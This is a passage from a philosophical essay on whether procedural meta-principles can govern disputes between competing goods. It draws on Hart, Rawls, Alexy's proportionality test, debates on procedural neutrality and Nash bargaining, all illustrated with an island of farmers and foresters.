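Despite their name, Hart's primary rules are not the upper tier, and they are not goods either. "No felling on the north slope" is a primary rule that the islanders might adopt because some of them value the forest. "Keep agreements" is also a primary rule, but it belongs in the upper tier. "Hear the other side before deciding" looks more like a secondary rule, but whether it is one depends on which of Hart's definitions we use. Gardner (2013) points out in *Why Law Might Emerge* that Hart first presented secondary rules as rules that confer powers, and later as any rules about other rules. "Hear the other side" limits how people use power they already have and confers none, so it fits only the later definition.

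It is more useful to ask what could serve the function of each secondary rule in a two-tier ethics. The rule of change is the easiest to match, because morality already includes promising. Hart noted that promising rests on a simple power-conferring rule, since people who promise give themselves new duties. If the foresters promise the farmers the north plots in exchange for the oldest grove, both communities take on new duties. A list that includes "keep agreements" therefore lets people make new rules for the lower tier, but it does not let them revise the list itself, as an amendment clause lets people revise a constitution.

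Recognition is harder, since people need to be able to tell a meta-principle from a norm that merely matters a lot to them. A written list would not be enough, because in Hart's view the crucial step is for people to accept the text as the proper way to settle doubts. The Parliament of the World's Religions wrote down its directives in 1993, but two people who disagree about sexual morality are unlikely to consult them for a ruling. A test could replace the text, but being procedural is not sufficient, as Bostrom's norm of shaming critics showed. A theorist would therefore have to rely on the arguments that justify the principles, and people disagree about those too.

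The largest gap is in adjudication. "Hear the other side" is a rule for how a judge should proceed, but it doesn't establish who the judge is. If the farmers think two hours was a fair hearing and the foresters think it was a sham, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

### Rawls's four-stage sequence

Hart's distinction has two levels, but such structures can have more. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described four stages. At each stage, the veil of ignorance lifts a little, and people make decisions within the limits set by the earlier ones. He took the idea from the United States Constitution and its history, and offered it as a way to apply principles of justice, not as a description of how real conventions and parliaments behave.

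1. People behind the full veil choose the principles of justice.
2. Delegates to a convention choose a constitution. They know general facts about their society, such as its resources and political culture, but nothing about themselves. Their constitution must satisfy the principles, and above all protect the equal liberties.
3. Legislators choose laws and economic policies, still without knowing their own place in society. Their laws must satisfy both the principles and the constitution. The principles about opportunity and economic inequality do most of their work here.
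4. Judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases, and citizens follow them. The veil has now gone completely.

At the first stage, the islanders might adopt the principle that both communities have an equal say. At the second, they set up an assembly that can change land use only by a two-thirds majority. The assembly then votes to open 20 plots to farming, and a warden decides whether a half-cleared plot counts as one of the 20. The warden may not reopen the decision to farm, and the assembly may not expel the foresters.

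The two-thirds rule is an intermediate rule, neither a good nor a meta-principle. It limits the assembly, but the islanders chose it to put a more general principle into practice, and another island might choose a different rule. A two-tier theory must allow for such rules. A principle like "hear the other side" can then be quite vague, because each community can work out the details for itself, much as Hampshire expected.

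Rawls also thought that the earlier stages only partly settle the later ones. Legislators can follow a just constitution and still pass an unjust law, so people need a standard for judging laws that doesn't depend on the procedure. This standard often allows more than one law, and in such cases, Rawls held, whichever of the acceptable laws the legislators pass is just. He called this *quasi-pure procedural justice*, as distinct from *pure procedural justice*, in which an outcome is just simply because a fair procedure produced it, as with a series of fair bets. If farming 20 plots and farming 30 are both compatible with everyone's rights, the assembly's vote makes one of them the just outcome, but a vote to starve the foresters would still be unjust.

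### The rights in constitutions

Few constitutions contain only procedural rules. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, divides the norms of democratic constitutions into two classes. The first sets up and organises legislatures, courts and administrations. The second limits what these bodies may do, mainly by giving people rights.

Some constitutional rights are themselves procedural. The Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution entitles criminal defendants to a speedy and public trial, an impartial jury and a lawyer, and these rights meet Herstein and Malcai's three conditions. But the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments even after a fair trial, and the Thirteenth forbids slavery no matter how many voters want it, with a disputed exception for punishing crime. The legal scholars John Hart Ely and Laurence Tribe disagreed about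 how much of the Constitution is fundamentally procedural. Still, anyone who models the upper tier on a constitution has a precedent for including something like Millidge's floor of rights.

Constitutional rights differ from a floor in one important way, which is that courts often weigh them against other aims.

### Alexy's proportionality test

Alexy distinguishes rules from principles. A rule, in his sense, is a definitive command, which people either obey or break. A principle is a requirement to realise something as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Alexy holds that constitutional rights have the character of principles. When a state measure interferes with such a right, he thinks a court should apply the proportionality test, which consists of three questions about the measure.

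A German case about cigarettes shows how this works. From 1991, packets had to carry warnings such as "Smoking causes cancer", printed after the words "The EC health ministers" and covering at least 4 per cent of a broad side. Five tobacco companies complained that the warnings were misleading because smokers would think smoking was the only cause of cancer. They also claimed that the warnings violated their freedom of expression, freedom of occupation and property rights. The companies lost on every point, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary, *Tobacco Company A, et al. v. Federal Republic of Germany* (1997).

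In *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the warnings on tobacco packets did not affect the manufacturers' freedom of expression, since anyone could see that the opinion was the ministers'. The court therefore applied the test to freedom of occupation. A commentary on the companies' own survey reported that around 90 per cent of smokers thought the manufacturers had nothing to do with the content of the warnings.

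1. **Suitability: does the measure promote its aim at all?** The aim was to protect consumers from the dangers of smoking. The government admitted that the warnings would not influence every smoker, but a measure passes this step if it helps to some degree. Laws seldom fail it. In Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the example of failure is a law that made falconers pass a shooting test to get a falconry licence.
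2. **Necessity: would a less intrusive measure work equally well?** The companies pointed out that another regulation required only the words "can cause cancer" for some substances. If a milder warning like that protected smokers just as well, the state would have to use it. In another case, the court overturned a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits, which shoppers might have mistaken for chocolate, because a label would have protected them equally well.
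3. **Proportionality in the narrower sense: is the aim important enough to justify the interference?** Alexy's "Law of Balancing" holds that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Printing a warning interferes only slightly with a cigarette maker's business, compared with a total ban on tobacco. The health risks are high, so the reasons for the warning are strong.

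The court held that the warnings met all the conditions, and called the result of the third step "obvious", according to Alexy.

He also expresses the third step as a formula. For a right and the aim that competes with it, the weight of the right is

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂).

*I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously omitting the measure would harm the competing aim. *A* is the abstract importance of each, and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy suggests scoring a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. The right prevails if *W* is above 1, the competing aim prevails if *W* is below 1, and the state may choose either if *W* is exactly 1. With the other factors equal, the tobacco companies' freedom has a weight of 1/4, so they lose easily.

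A closer case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with freedom of expression, which would score 4. The first insult came in a piece that gave joke birth names to several people, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most. This gives a weight of at least 4/2, or 2, so the magazine should not have had to pay for that insult. The second insult humiliated him and did serious harm, so the weight is 4/4, a tie, and the award for it could stand.

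Alexy stresses that the numbers only stand for judgements, which judges still have to support with arguments. Petersen argues in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality* that the theory only partly matches the German court's practice, so it is safer to treat it as a proposal about how to weigh rights than as a description of what judges do.

### Weighing rights or treating them as absolute

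If a right were an absolute limit, a court would only have to decide whether a measure violates it. Habermas objects that when courts instead weigh rights against ordinary policy goals, rights lose their strict priority and a "fire wall" collapses. He adds that there are no rational standards for the weighing.

Alexy answers the second charge by noting that judges give reasons for their ratings, for example that the word "cripple" is humiliating. The ratings therefore need not be arbitrary, though two judges could give good reasons for different ratings. Against the first charge, he argues that rights grow disproportionately stronger as the interference gets worse, which is why his scale doubles at each step. But on the three-step scale, the most serious interference and the most important reasons for it both score 4, and when they tie, the state may go ahead. Alexy writes that extreme interferences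 can "scarcely ever" be justified, whereas defenders of absolute rights hold that they never can be.

Suppose a river is about to flood the island's farms. The farmers can stop it only by cutting down some trees on the common land tonight, while the foresters are away at a festival. If "hear the other side" is an absolute limit, the farmers must let the farms flood. Under a proportionality test, they would ask whether cutting down the trees would really stop the flood, whether a messenger could reach the festival in time, and whether the threatened loss is serious enough to justify acting without a hearing. The proportionality test seems better here. It also gives a sensible result in the case of the clerk who delivered a notice an hour late, since that breach is minor and the good at stake may be great.

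Weighing meta-principles against goods considerably weakens a two-tier theory, however. The farmers are now weighing their harvest against a meta-principle, so the upper tier differs from the goods only in carrying more weight. A farmer who cares enough about grain may also start to see emergencies everywhere. One compromise would be to weigh most meta-principles but keep a few as absolute rules. Germany's constitution has both kinds of provision, since it declares human dignity inviolable but allows general laws to limit freedom of expression.

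### What does not carry over to morality

Legislators can change the law on a chosen date, but nobody can change morality this way. In *Justice and Morality*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart observes that it makes sense to say that an act will be a crime from 1 January 1960, but not that it will stop being immoral tomorrow. He compares this to the story of a headmaster who announced that, from next term, it would be a tradition for senior boys to wear a certain dress. Hart thinks the idea of a moral legislature is "repugnant to the whole notion of morality", so the difficulty is more than the lack of such an institution. Küng and Millidge could therefore write lists of principles but could not bring them into force by publishing them.

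The lack of a founding act matters less than it may seem. If only an authorised lawmaker can make law, someone must have authorised the first lawmakers, someone must have authorised that person, and so on. Gardner explains that Hart ends this regress with custom, in which officials share a practice of treating certain sources as law. On this view, a constitution also depends on what people keep doing after it is founded. A two-tier ethics could have a similar basis if the islanders regularly heard each other and criticised anyone who didn't.

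But custom supports the two in different ways. Berman (2024), in *How Practices Make Principles and How Principles Make Rules*, notes that an ordinary social norm exists only if people support it in practice, whereas a law can exist even if nobody has heard of it, as long as it follows from more basic norms that people do support in practice. So an obscure statute can survive decades of neglect that would end a custom of hearing opponents. Custom also does not justify a norm. Berman gives the example of Mali, where norms do direct parents to have their daughters' genitals cut, but it does not follow that parents should.

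Law and morality also rely on different kinds of pressure. Legal pressure is typically a threat of punishment, while moral pressure, according to Hart, is typically an appeal to a respect for the rule that the speaker presumes the listener shares. The farmer who doesn't care what the foresters think may not have that respect. But Hart allowed that legal standards of honesty and humanity may eventually raise a society's morals. If the island's assembly required hearings for a generation, people might become ashamed to decide without holding one.

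### Whether morality can have a procedure without institutions

These differences suggest an objection to the idea of a procedural upper tier. Law has procedural norms because its courts and legislatures need rules for how to operate. Morality has no such institutions, so it seems to have nothing for a procedure to govern. The philosopher Christopher Wellman has argued that nobody has a right to due process before there are institutions to provide it. If this is right in general, the islanders are not bound by the principle "hear the other side" until the island has an assembly or a court.

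Herstein and Malcai reply, with examples, that their definition of a procedural norm requires no institution, so such a norm can apply to two people in a kitchen.

The first example, from David Enoch, concerns a malicious rumour at work. You don't know who spread it, so you pick a colleague at random, blame him and stop inviting him to lunch. By luck, he is the culprit. Enoch thinks you have still wronged him, because you had no evidence. The norm you broke governs how you decide whether you may blame someone, and it would apply equally if he were innocent.

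Another example is the end of a love affair. People are free to leave their partners, but Herstein and Malcai think that, except in abusive relationships, they ought at least sometimes to hear what the partner has to say before deciding. The partner may say something new, but Herstein and Malcai think the hearing can matter even if nothing new comes out, because it shows respect for the partner and for what the couple shared. They point out that in Genesis, God let Adam and Eve explain themselves before expelling them from Eden, even though he presumably already knew the facts.

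They also describe children who vote on which game to play, and two people with equal claims to something they can't divide. Many would say that the two should draw lots. The draw creates a reason to prefer one claim when there was none before.

A critic could reply that the rumour case involves no special procedural norm. Perhaps what you ought to do simply depends on what you believe, and you had no grounds to believe this colleague was guilty. Herstein and Malcai answer that the norm requires you to decide on the best evidence available, not on what you believe is the best evidence, so someone who sincerely mistakes office gossip for proof still breaks it.

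This answer seems right, and the rumour and the love affair together give good reason to think that people can owe each other evidence and a hearing without any institution. The votes and the lotteries are less convincing examples of morality without institutions. Children who agree to abide by a vote have set up a very small, temporary institution, and if one child never agreed to vote, it is less clear why the result should bind her. So "hear the other side" could bind the islanders before they have an assembly, but "the majority decides" probably binds them only under an arrangement they already accept.

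### What the list must supply for itself

Much of a constitution can be vague because judges will interpret it later. Meta-principles have no judges to interpret them, so they have to be clear enough for opponents to apply themselves. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart notes that people often play competitive games without an official scorer and usually agree on the score, even though each player wants to win. They can agree because the scoring rule has a clear core. A rule that gives each community two hours to speak, which also suited lexical priority, has a clear core too, so the islanders could apply it without judges.

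The lack of judges is also a reason to be wary of proportionality in morals. In the German cases, a court with no stake in cigarettes or satire rated the interferences, and both sides had to accept its ratings. Without a court, the farmers would do the rating on the night of the flood. They would probably rate the danger as serious and the foresters' loss as light, and the foresters would disagree when they came home. A list of principles for people without judges should therefore settle as much of the weighing as it can in advance. For example, it could allow action without a hearing only to save lives or homes, and require a hearing afterwards. It also needs to rank its principles if they are likely to conflict.

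The islanders could instead appoint an arbitrator to make quick and final decisions, but Hart warns that a scorer whose rulings are final can still be wrong, drunk or dishonest. If the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players accept this, they are playing a different game, which he calls "scorer's discretion". Similarly, if an arbitrator always found the farmers' hearings fair, the principle would give the foresters little protection. The islanders would have to keep judging the arbitrator's decisions by the principle, much as players can still tell when a run has not been scored.

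Finally, the list needs enough support to work without police. Hart thought that a society without officials could last only if those who reject its rules are a minority, since otherwise they would have too little social pressure to fear. For the islanders, a majority of the whole island may not be enough. If most farmers reject a principle and only the foresters defend it, a farmer who breaks it will face disapproval from people whose opinion she already ignores. She is more likely to mind disapproval from other farmers.

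## Whether procedural rules can be neutral between goods

Farmers will hesitate to criticise another farmer for breaking a rule if they suspect that the rule exists to save the forest. A defender of the upper tier wants to assure them that it is neutral between forest and grain. This could mean two things. A rule has *neutrality of aim* if the case for it does not depend on the worth of any one good. It has *neutrality of effect* if all goods fare equally well under it. Rawls drew this distinction in 1993. He thought a just state could have neutral aims in some sense, but he abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable.

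Whether a rule is neutral in aim depends on the reasons people give for it, and they may give different reasons for the same rule. A forester might want to require a two-thirds majority for ploughing because she loves trees, which is not a neutral reason. Another islander might want the same rule because ploughing is hard to undo. That reason is neutral, and it would also lead her to require two thirds before anyone planted a foreign weed that nobody could remove.

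### Why no rule has neutral effects

Suppose the islanders vote every year on each wild plot, and each side always has an even chance of winning. The communities have the same rights under this rule. But a ploughed plot takes centuries to recover, so the foresters have to win every vote to keep a plot wild. The chance that a given plot is still wild after ten years is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

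The islanders could instead divide the land so that both goods do equally well. Suppose farming succeeds in proportion to its land, so that 50 plots achieve 50 per cent of what the farmers hope for. The foresters value a large, unbroken forest more than scattered woods, so suppose *w* wild plots achieve *w*²/100 per cent of what they hope for. An even split then gives the foresters only 25 per cent. The two goods do equally well when *w*²/100 = 100 − *w*, or at about 62 wild plots, where both communities achieve about 38 per cent. But this number depends on a theory of what makes a forest good, and a farmer who thinks 50 plots are plenty of forest for anyone will reject the formula.

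Even an agreed formula would fail if a third good were added. Suppose Edda believes that the land is sacred and that no human may decide its use. If the islanders decide on a division, by whatever rule, Edda's good fails completely, while farming or wilderness or both get something. If they decide nothing, the land stays wild and farming fails completely. The three goods cannot all do equally well. So the fact that a good does badly under a rule doesn't show that the rule is unfair, and a defender of the upper tier has to rely on neutrality of aim.

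### Pure procedural justice and the coin flip

The simplest way to keep a rule's aim neutral would be to judge results only by the procedure that led to them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three relations between procedures and just results. Sharing a cake among friends can be perfect procedural justice, because they know that equal slices are fair and can ensure them by having the person who cuts take the last piece. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful court can fail to reach it. Fair gambling is pure procedural justice, because the only standard for the right distribution of winnings is that the bets produced it.

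If lawmaking, like gambling, needed only a fair procedure, the islanders would never have to discuss what forests are worth. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin flip would then be a good way to make laws, since it gives both sides the same chance, yet nobody wants laws made that way. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he concludes that people must want more from democracy than fairness, and that part of its authority comes from tending to reach better decisions than chance would.

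A defender of pure procedure could reply that a coin flip isn't fair in the relevant sense because it ignores what people think. The islanders could fix this by drawing one ballot from the box and enacting the choice on it. If 70 of them want farms and 30 want forest, the foresters have a 30 per cent chance, and every voter has the same influence. This is not an absurd way to divide land, and foresters who are certain to lose a majority vote might prefer it. It would be a terrible way to decide whether to let a ship with fever aboard land its passengers. Estlund's point therefore seems strongest where some decisions would be mistakes no matter what procedure produced them. A vote about land can also involve such mistakes, such as when one plan would leave people hungry.

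In *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998), the legal theorist Michel Rosenfeld finds a similar difficulty in social contract theories. He thinks they are either purely procedural but not just, or just but "only derivatively procedural". If the islanders bargained without rules, the procedure alone would determine the result, but the strong could dictate the terms. Bargaining behind Rawls's veil would produce fairer terms, but only because Rawls had first decided that strength and numbers should not count.

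### Cohen's argument that procedure and substance come together

Hampshire hoped that people who disagree about what is just could still agree on how to settle their disputes. Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), sums up this position in the slogan that people may reasonably insist on being heard but not on winning. Cohen thinks that anyone who accepts this is already committed to more than procedure. He defines a procedural value as one that people use to assess procedures without regard to their results.

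Cohen's main example is a society with several religions, whose members all accept the same democratic procedure. Everyone may vote, speak and stand for office. A majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires worship on Sundays. The minority can still campaign for repeal, so the procedure remains intact. But its members believe that God has commanded them to worship on another day, and they do not regard this as a preference they could trade away. Cohen asks how they could have consented to a procedure that might realistically lead to such an amendment. They would be much more likely to accept one that gave the majority no power over worship.

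Someone on Hampshire's side could answer that the society only needs a different procedure, such as a supermajority for laws about religion. Cohen replies that this "gives away the game". People would choose the supermajority because it better protects religious practice, so their agreement on procedure would depend on agreeing that this protection matters, though not on agreeing about religion itself.

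Cohen also argues that being heard requires more than a vote. If the islanders forbid a forester to voice her opinions at the meeting, she might as well have no vote. She also has little influence if she cannot read the proposals, so fair procedure is a reason to have public schools. In 1993 the highest court of Massachusetts reasoned similarly when it held that the state must educate rich and poor children alike, chiefly to prepare them to take part in self-government.

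Cohen then asks why people should have a hearing at all. One reason is that their convictions can oblige them to speak about public affairs. Another is that equal political rights publicly recognize their equal worth. Both reasons apply beyond politics. A woman whose conscience requires her to speak at a public meeting may feel just as bound to pray at home, so a reason for free debate is also a reason for religious liberty. Cohen also argues that the interest in recognition supports Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. This step is much less convincing, because many people who accept universal suffrage think they can respect the poor as equals without that principle.

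Hampshire's own views also support Cohen. Hampshire held that slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes are unjust everywhere, but a majority could vote for any of them. He therefore needs a procedure in which people must give reasons for the burdens they impose, and Cohen thinks that in a democracy these reasons may not include the claim that some people are worth less than others.

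Many readers will still feel that procedural principles demand less of people than substantive ones do. Cohen thinks deeper moral disagreement leaves people with less to agree on, but does not leave them agreeing on procedure and divided on substance. He draws an analogy with constructivists in the philosophy of mathematics, who reject some proofs that other mathematicians accept. If everyone used the word "theorem" only for results that both camps accept, there would be fewer theorems, but there would still be theorems about both even and odd numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that people can agree on procedural principles but not on substantive ones. It does not show that they can agree on every substantive principle as easily as on a fair hearing. A ban on forced worship is probably easier to accept than the difference principle, and perhaps easier than any exact voting rule.

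Cohen's argument is also conditional. He claims only that if people with different moralities can agree on democratic procedure, they can agree on some substance too. He notes that a nihilist could accept this claim and conclude that such people can agree on neither.

### The exchange between Rawls and Habermas

Rawls and Habermas debated the issue in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. Habermas objected that Rawls settles too much in advance. The parties behind the veil of ignorance choose the principles, so basic rights already limit what citizens may decide together. Citizens cannot "reignite the radical democratic embers" of that original choice in their civic life. Habermas considered his own theory more modest because it describes a procedure of public reasoning and leaves more of the answers to participants.

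Rawls replied that Habermas's theory is substantive too. Its ideal discussion is open to everyone, free of coercion and impartial between the participants, and someone could reject these values. Drawing on Cohen, he argued that the justice of a procedure always depends on the justice of its likely outcomes, except in special cases like gambling. For example, a trial procedure would not be fair if it regularly convicted the innocent.

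Charles Larmore (1999) argues in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* that Rawls and Habermas both overlooked a commitment they share. Each wanted political principles to draw their authority from the citizens themselves rather than from a higher moral standard. But this view leaves open why a government should seek its citizens' agreement. Modern dictators also claim to express the will of the people, and a ruler could aim at the greatest general welfare rather than agreement. Habermas's principle (D), which ties valid norms to the possible agreement of everyone they affect, does not explain why anyone should adopt it.

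Larmore's answer is respect for persons. People can think and act on reasons, and a government that secures obedience by threats alone uses this ability only to get what it wants. To respect people, it must be able to justify its rules to them as well as to itself. This norm cannot owe its authority to citizens' agreement, because it is their reason for seeking agreement. Larmore applies it only to rules backed by force, since he thinks we may sometimes judge others by standards they reject.

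This seems right, and it limits what a two-tier theorist can claim. An upper tier based on agreement depends on at least one moral commitment. But that commitment is not a good like wilderness or piety, and someone who accepts it can remain entirely neutral between forest and grain.

### Ely and Tribe on the US Constitution

American lawyers have argued over a practical version of the same problem. When judges strike down a law that elected legislators passed, critics accuse them of imposing their own values. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely suggested how judges could avoid this. He read the US Constitution as mainly protecting fair representation, so he thought judges should leave most choices between values to legislators and intervene only when the political process fails. In his view, it fails when those in power stop voters from removing them, or when a majority denies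 a minority fair representation out of prejudice. Ely built on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court opinion, which suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for closer review.

Parts of the Constitution fit this reading badly. Ely explained free speech by its role in politics but admitted that the framers protected religion partly as "an important substantive value". Cohen finds this combination puzzling, because someone who accepts that the Constitution protects religion for its own sake has less reason to deny that it could protect speech in the same way.

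Laurence Tribe made a deeper objection in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). Every law has losers, and judges need to know which of them lost unfairly. Laws against picking pockets burden pickpockets, and a law against the Mass would burden Catholics. Both groups may be small, unpopular and without allies in the legislature. Tribe argued that judges cannot tell the two cases apart without a substantive view of which activities people have a right to engage in.

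Suppose the island's assembly bans setting fire to standing timber and also bans the foresters' custom of burying their dead among the oldest trees. Arsonists and foresters have both lost a vote. Ely had an answer for cases like arson. He pointed out that a law against burglary closely fits an obvious and important purpose, protecting homes, so prejudice isn't needed to explain it. But the farmers will say the burial ban also has a purpose, such as clean water or decency. A judge who calls this a pretext must decide how much clean water and decency matter, and how much it matters to be buried with one's ancestors.

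Tribe seems to be right about minorities. Ely's theory works better when those in power block the process, for example by cancelling an election, because anyone who accepts equal votes can object to that without taking a view about forests. But a commitment to equal votes doesn't settle who should get a vote. Joe Carlsmith observes that when a decision could fix the values of later generations, even a highly inclusive democratic process may include only a tiny share of the people it affects.

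People's views on whether procedural rules can be neutral do not settle which institutions they should want. In Boston Review, the reviewer of Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* notes that Habermas calls his theory procedural but accepts courts that can overturn laws, whereas Ronald Dworkin judges democracy partly by its results but does not think it must have such courts.

### Raz on whether neutrality is desirable

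Cohen and Tribe doubt that procedures can be neutral. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz questioned why governments should aim for neutrality. He defended *perfectionism*, the view that a state may act on judgements about which ways of life are good. He argued that shaping one's own life is good only if one uses that freedom for something worthwhile, so a wide choice of degrading lives does people little good.

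Raz added that many good options depend on other people. Monogamous marriage, for example, requires a culture that recognises it. If people neglect such a practice, it may disappear even for those who would have chosen it, so the state has a reason to help sustain it. Raz thought the state should mostly use mild means, such as subsidies and education, because threats of force damage the freedom he wanted to protect. He also thought many incompatible ways of life could be good, so his perfectionism does not mean imposing a single one.

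Governments are fallible about fairness as well as the good, so the natural reply to Raz, that governments often judge badly, is a reason for caution about both. A better reply is that a two-tier theory can accept much of what he wanted. If the islanders hear everyone and then vote to pay for forest paths because walking in a forest is good for people, they are pursuing a good within the rules. Larmore likewise thinks that the demand for reasonable agreement applies mainly to constitutional principles, and that majorities may sometimes appeal to disputed ideals in ordinary decisions. The conflict arises if a perfectionist wants to put forest walks in the upper tier, where a later majority could not easily vote against them.

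### Why value pluralism does not lead directly to liberal rules

Some liberals have hoped to derive freedom of choice from the nature of value. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic goods that cannot be reduced to one. James Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, traces it to Isaiah Berlin and finds four claims in Berlin's work that later pluralists repeat in some form: goods differ in kind, can conflict, are sometimes incommensurable (roughly, they have no common measure), and are in some sense objective. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin argued that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they must choose between conflicting goods.

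The argument from pluralism to liberal rules can be put as follows.

1. There are many real goods, and no single ranking of them is correct for everyone.
2. A state that makes everyone live by one ranking therefore lacks a good justification for doing so.
3. So the state should let people choose for themselves.

Choosing freely is itself one good among others. Suppose the elders of a farming village decide what each family grows, and the villagers love the closeness that comes from working to a common plan. If each family chose for itself, the village would gain freedom and lose some of this closeness. Pluralists say that both are real goods and that no single ranking of goods is correct for everyone. A state that insisted on free choice would therefore be imposing a ranking on the villagers. Bourke calls the general difficulty the "priority problem".

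Larmore describes how liberals came to face this problem in practice. Locke, Kant and Mill defended limits on government as part of a wider individualist philosophy, which held that people should be ready to revise any way of life on reflection. Critics influenced by Romanticism answered that some ways of life are good only for people who feel they belong to them and never think of them as chosen. So individualism became another ideal about which reasonable people disagree.

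William Galston, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), tries to avoid ranking freedom first. He argues that pluralism removes a common excuse for coercion, that one way of life is best for everybody, so anyone who wants to use force must find a different reason. This argument works well against a zealot but less well against the elders, who need only say that their way of life is one of the good ones and will die out if families go their own way. John Gray also starts from pluralism in his case for modus vivendi, but he thinks it undermines liberalism, because a regime that puts liberty first is only one of those under which people can live well.

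Bourke tries to avoid the problem by defending basic rights and a democracy in which citizens deliberate together on grounds that don't rank particular goods, such as the limits of what people know and the merits of procedures. This is close to a two-tier structure and seems more promising than Berlin's argument. But the claim that *everyone* should take part in deliberation assumes that everyone's view counts, and that assumption does not follow from there being many goods.

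### A thinner and less disputed upper tier

The best reply to all these objections is to give up the claim to complete neutrality. The upper tier need only be thinner and less disputed than the goods it governs. One principle is thinner than another if accepting it requires believing less about what is good. An islander has to believe a particular theory of forests to accept "keep 62 plots wild", but she can accept "hear both communities" if she believes only that the members of both deserve attention, which is compatible with almost any view of land or God. The same test could admit a ban on forced worship, although the ban isn't procedural.

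Nate Soares's post *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) is about leaving humanity's long-term future to a good process if people survive the arrival of advanced AI. One commenter writes, "There is no neutral procedure," and adds that people can be okay with this.

The hardest test of this reply is someone who rejects equal standing. Suppose Maud, whose ancestors settled the island first, believes that only the founding families should govern. She doesn't mind whether the land is wild or farmed, so long as later arrivals have no say. The upper tier is not neutral towards her, because it denies her the power to shut other people out, which is what she cares about most. She loses nothing else, since under "hear the other side" she may still argue for rule by the founding families and live by her beliefs among relatives who share them.

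Theorists of fair procedure have mostly declined to argue with people like Maud. Cohen notes that Hampshire called moralities with no room for fair procedure "evil moralities". In a 1997 essay, now in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), Rawls writes that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way", referring to people who reject constitutional democracy and its demand that citizens offer each other terms that all, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept. Rainer Forst, in an essay also titled *Political Liberalism*, points out that Rawls's conception of justice determines which moral and religious doctrines count as reasonable. Rawls therefore cannot cite the agreement of all reasonable doctrines as independent evidence for equal standing, because his conception already counts any doctrine that denies equal standing as unreasonable.

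A defender of the upper tier also cannot rely on equal standing being less disputed than other values, because that depends on who is disputing it. In his 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel recalls the American debates of 1858, in which Senator Stephen Douglas argued that, because people disagreed about slavery, the national government should take no position and let each territory decide. Sandel asks how a theory that sets controversial moral views aside could show that Douglas was wrong. A follower of Rawls can appeal to the equality of citizens, but Sandel replies that American political culture at the time was arguably hospitable to slavery. If Americans had admitted only widely accepted principles to an upper tier, they might have left out equal standing even though enslaved people needed its protection.

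A two-tier theorist should therefore argue for equal standing directly, perhaps from Larmore's idea of respect, and use thinness to choose among the principles compatible with it. "Hear both communities" and "let the founding families decide" are about equally thin, since neither depends on a view about forests, grain or God. The hearing is better because the later arrivals are people too, and the decision will affect their lives on the island. This is a moral argument about people, which Maud may not accept, but the islanders can make it without saying anything about how to use the land.

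## How goods are negotiated under fixed rules

After the islanders accept principles such as "hear both communities", they still have to decide what to do with their 100 plots. They could bargain, vote, try to persuade one another, or divide the island and live apart. Each procedure suits some disputes better than others.

### Bargaining

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the standard mathematical account of bargaining. Nash imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences, bargain equally well, and cannot affect each other's well-being without consent. He represented their preferences by utilities, numbers that reflect the gambles a person would accept. If every wild plot adds the same amount to the foresters' utility, for example, they are as happy with 50 wild plots for certain as with a coin toss between 100 and none.

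Nash wanted a rule that would pick one agreement from any set of possible agreements, given the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if negotiation fails. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, restate his conditions as four axioms. In plain words:

1. No other possible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
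2. If the parties are in identical positions, they get the same utility.
3. If agreements that they would not have chosen become impossible, their choice stays the same.
4. Their choice does not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities if talks fail. In other words, they maximise the product of their gains.

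The proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to zero and choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. No possible agreement can then have utilities totaling more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1) could give a product above the maximum of 1. All possible agreements therefore fit inside a square that has one side along the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2 and treats the parties symmetrically. If every point in the square were possible, the first two axioms would select (1, 1). By the third, the parties still choose (1, 1) when the extra points are removed.

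The fourth axiom is useful to a two-tier theory because it lets the islanders bargain without a common measure of forest and grain. If the farmers insisted that each plot mattered ten times as much to them as to the foresters, the product would be ten times as large for every division, so the same division would still have the largest product.

Let *x* be the number of wild plots, and suppose that the foresters' utility is *x* and the farmers' is 100 − *x*. Suppose also that if talks fail, the mainland government will turn all the common land into a quarry, which is worth nothing to either community. The disagreement point is then (0, 0). The communities maximise *x*(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 50.

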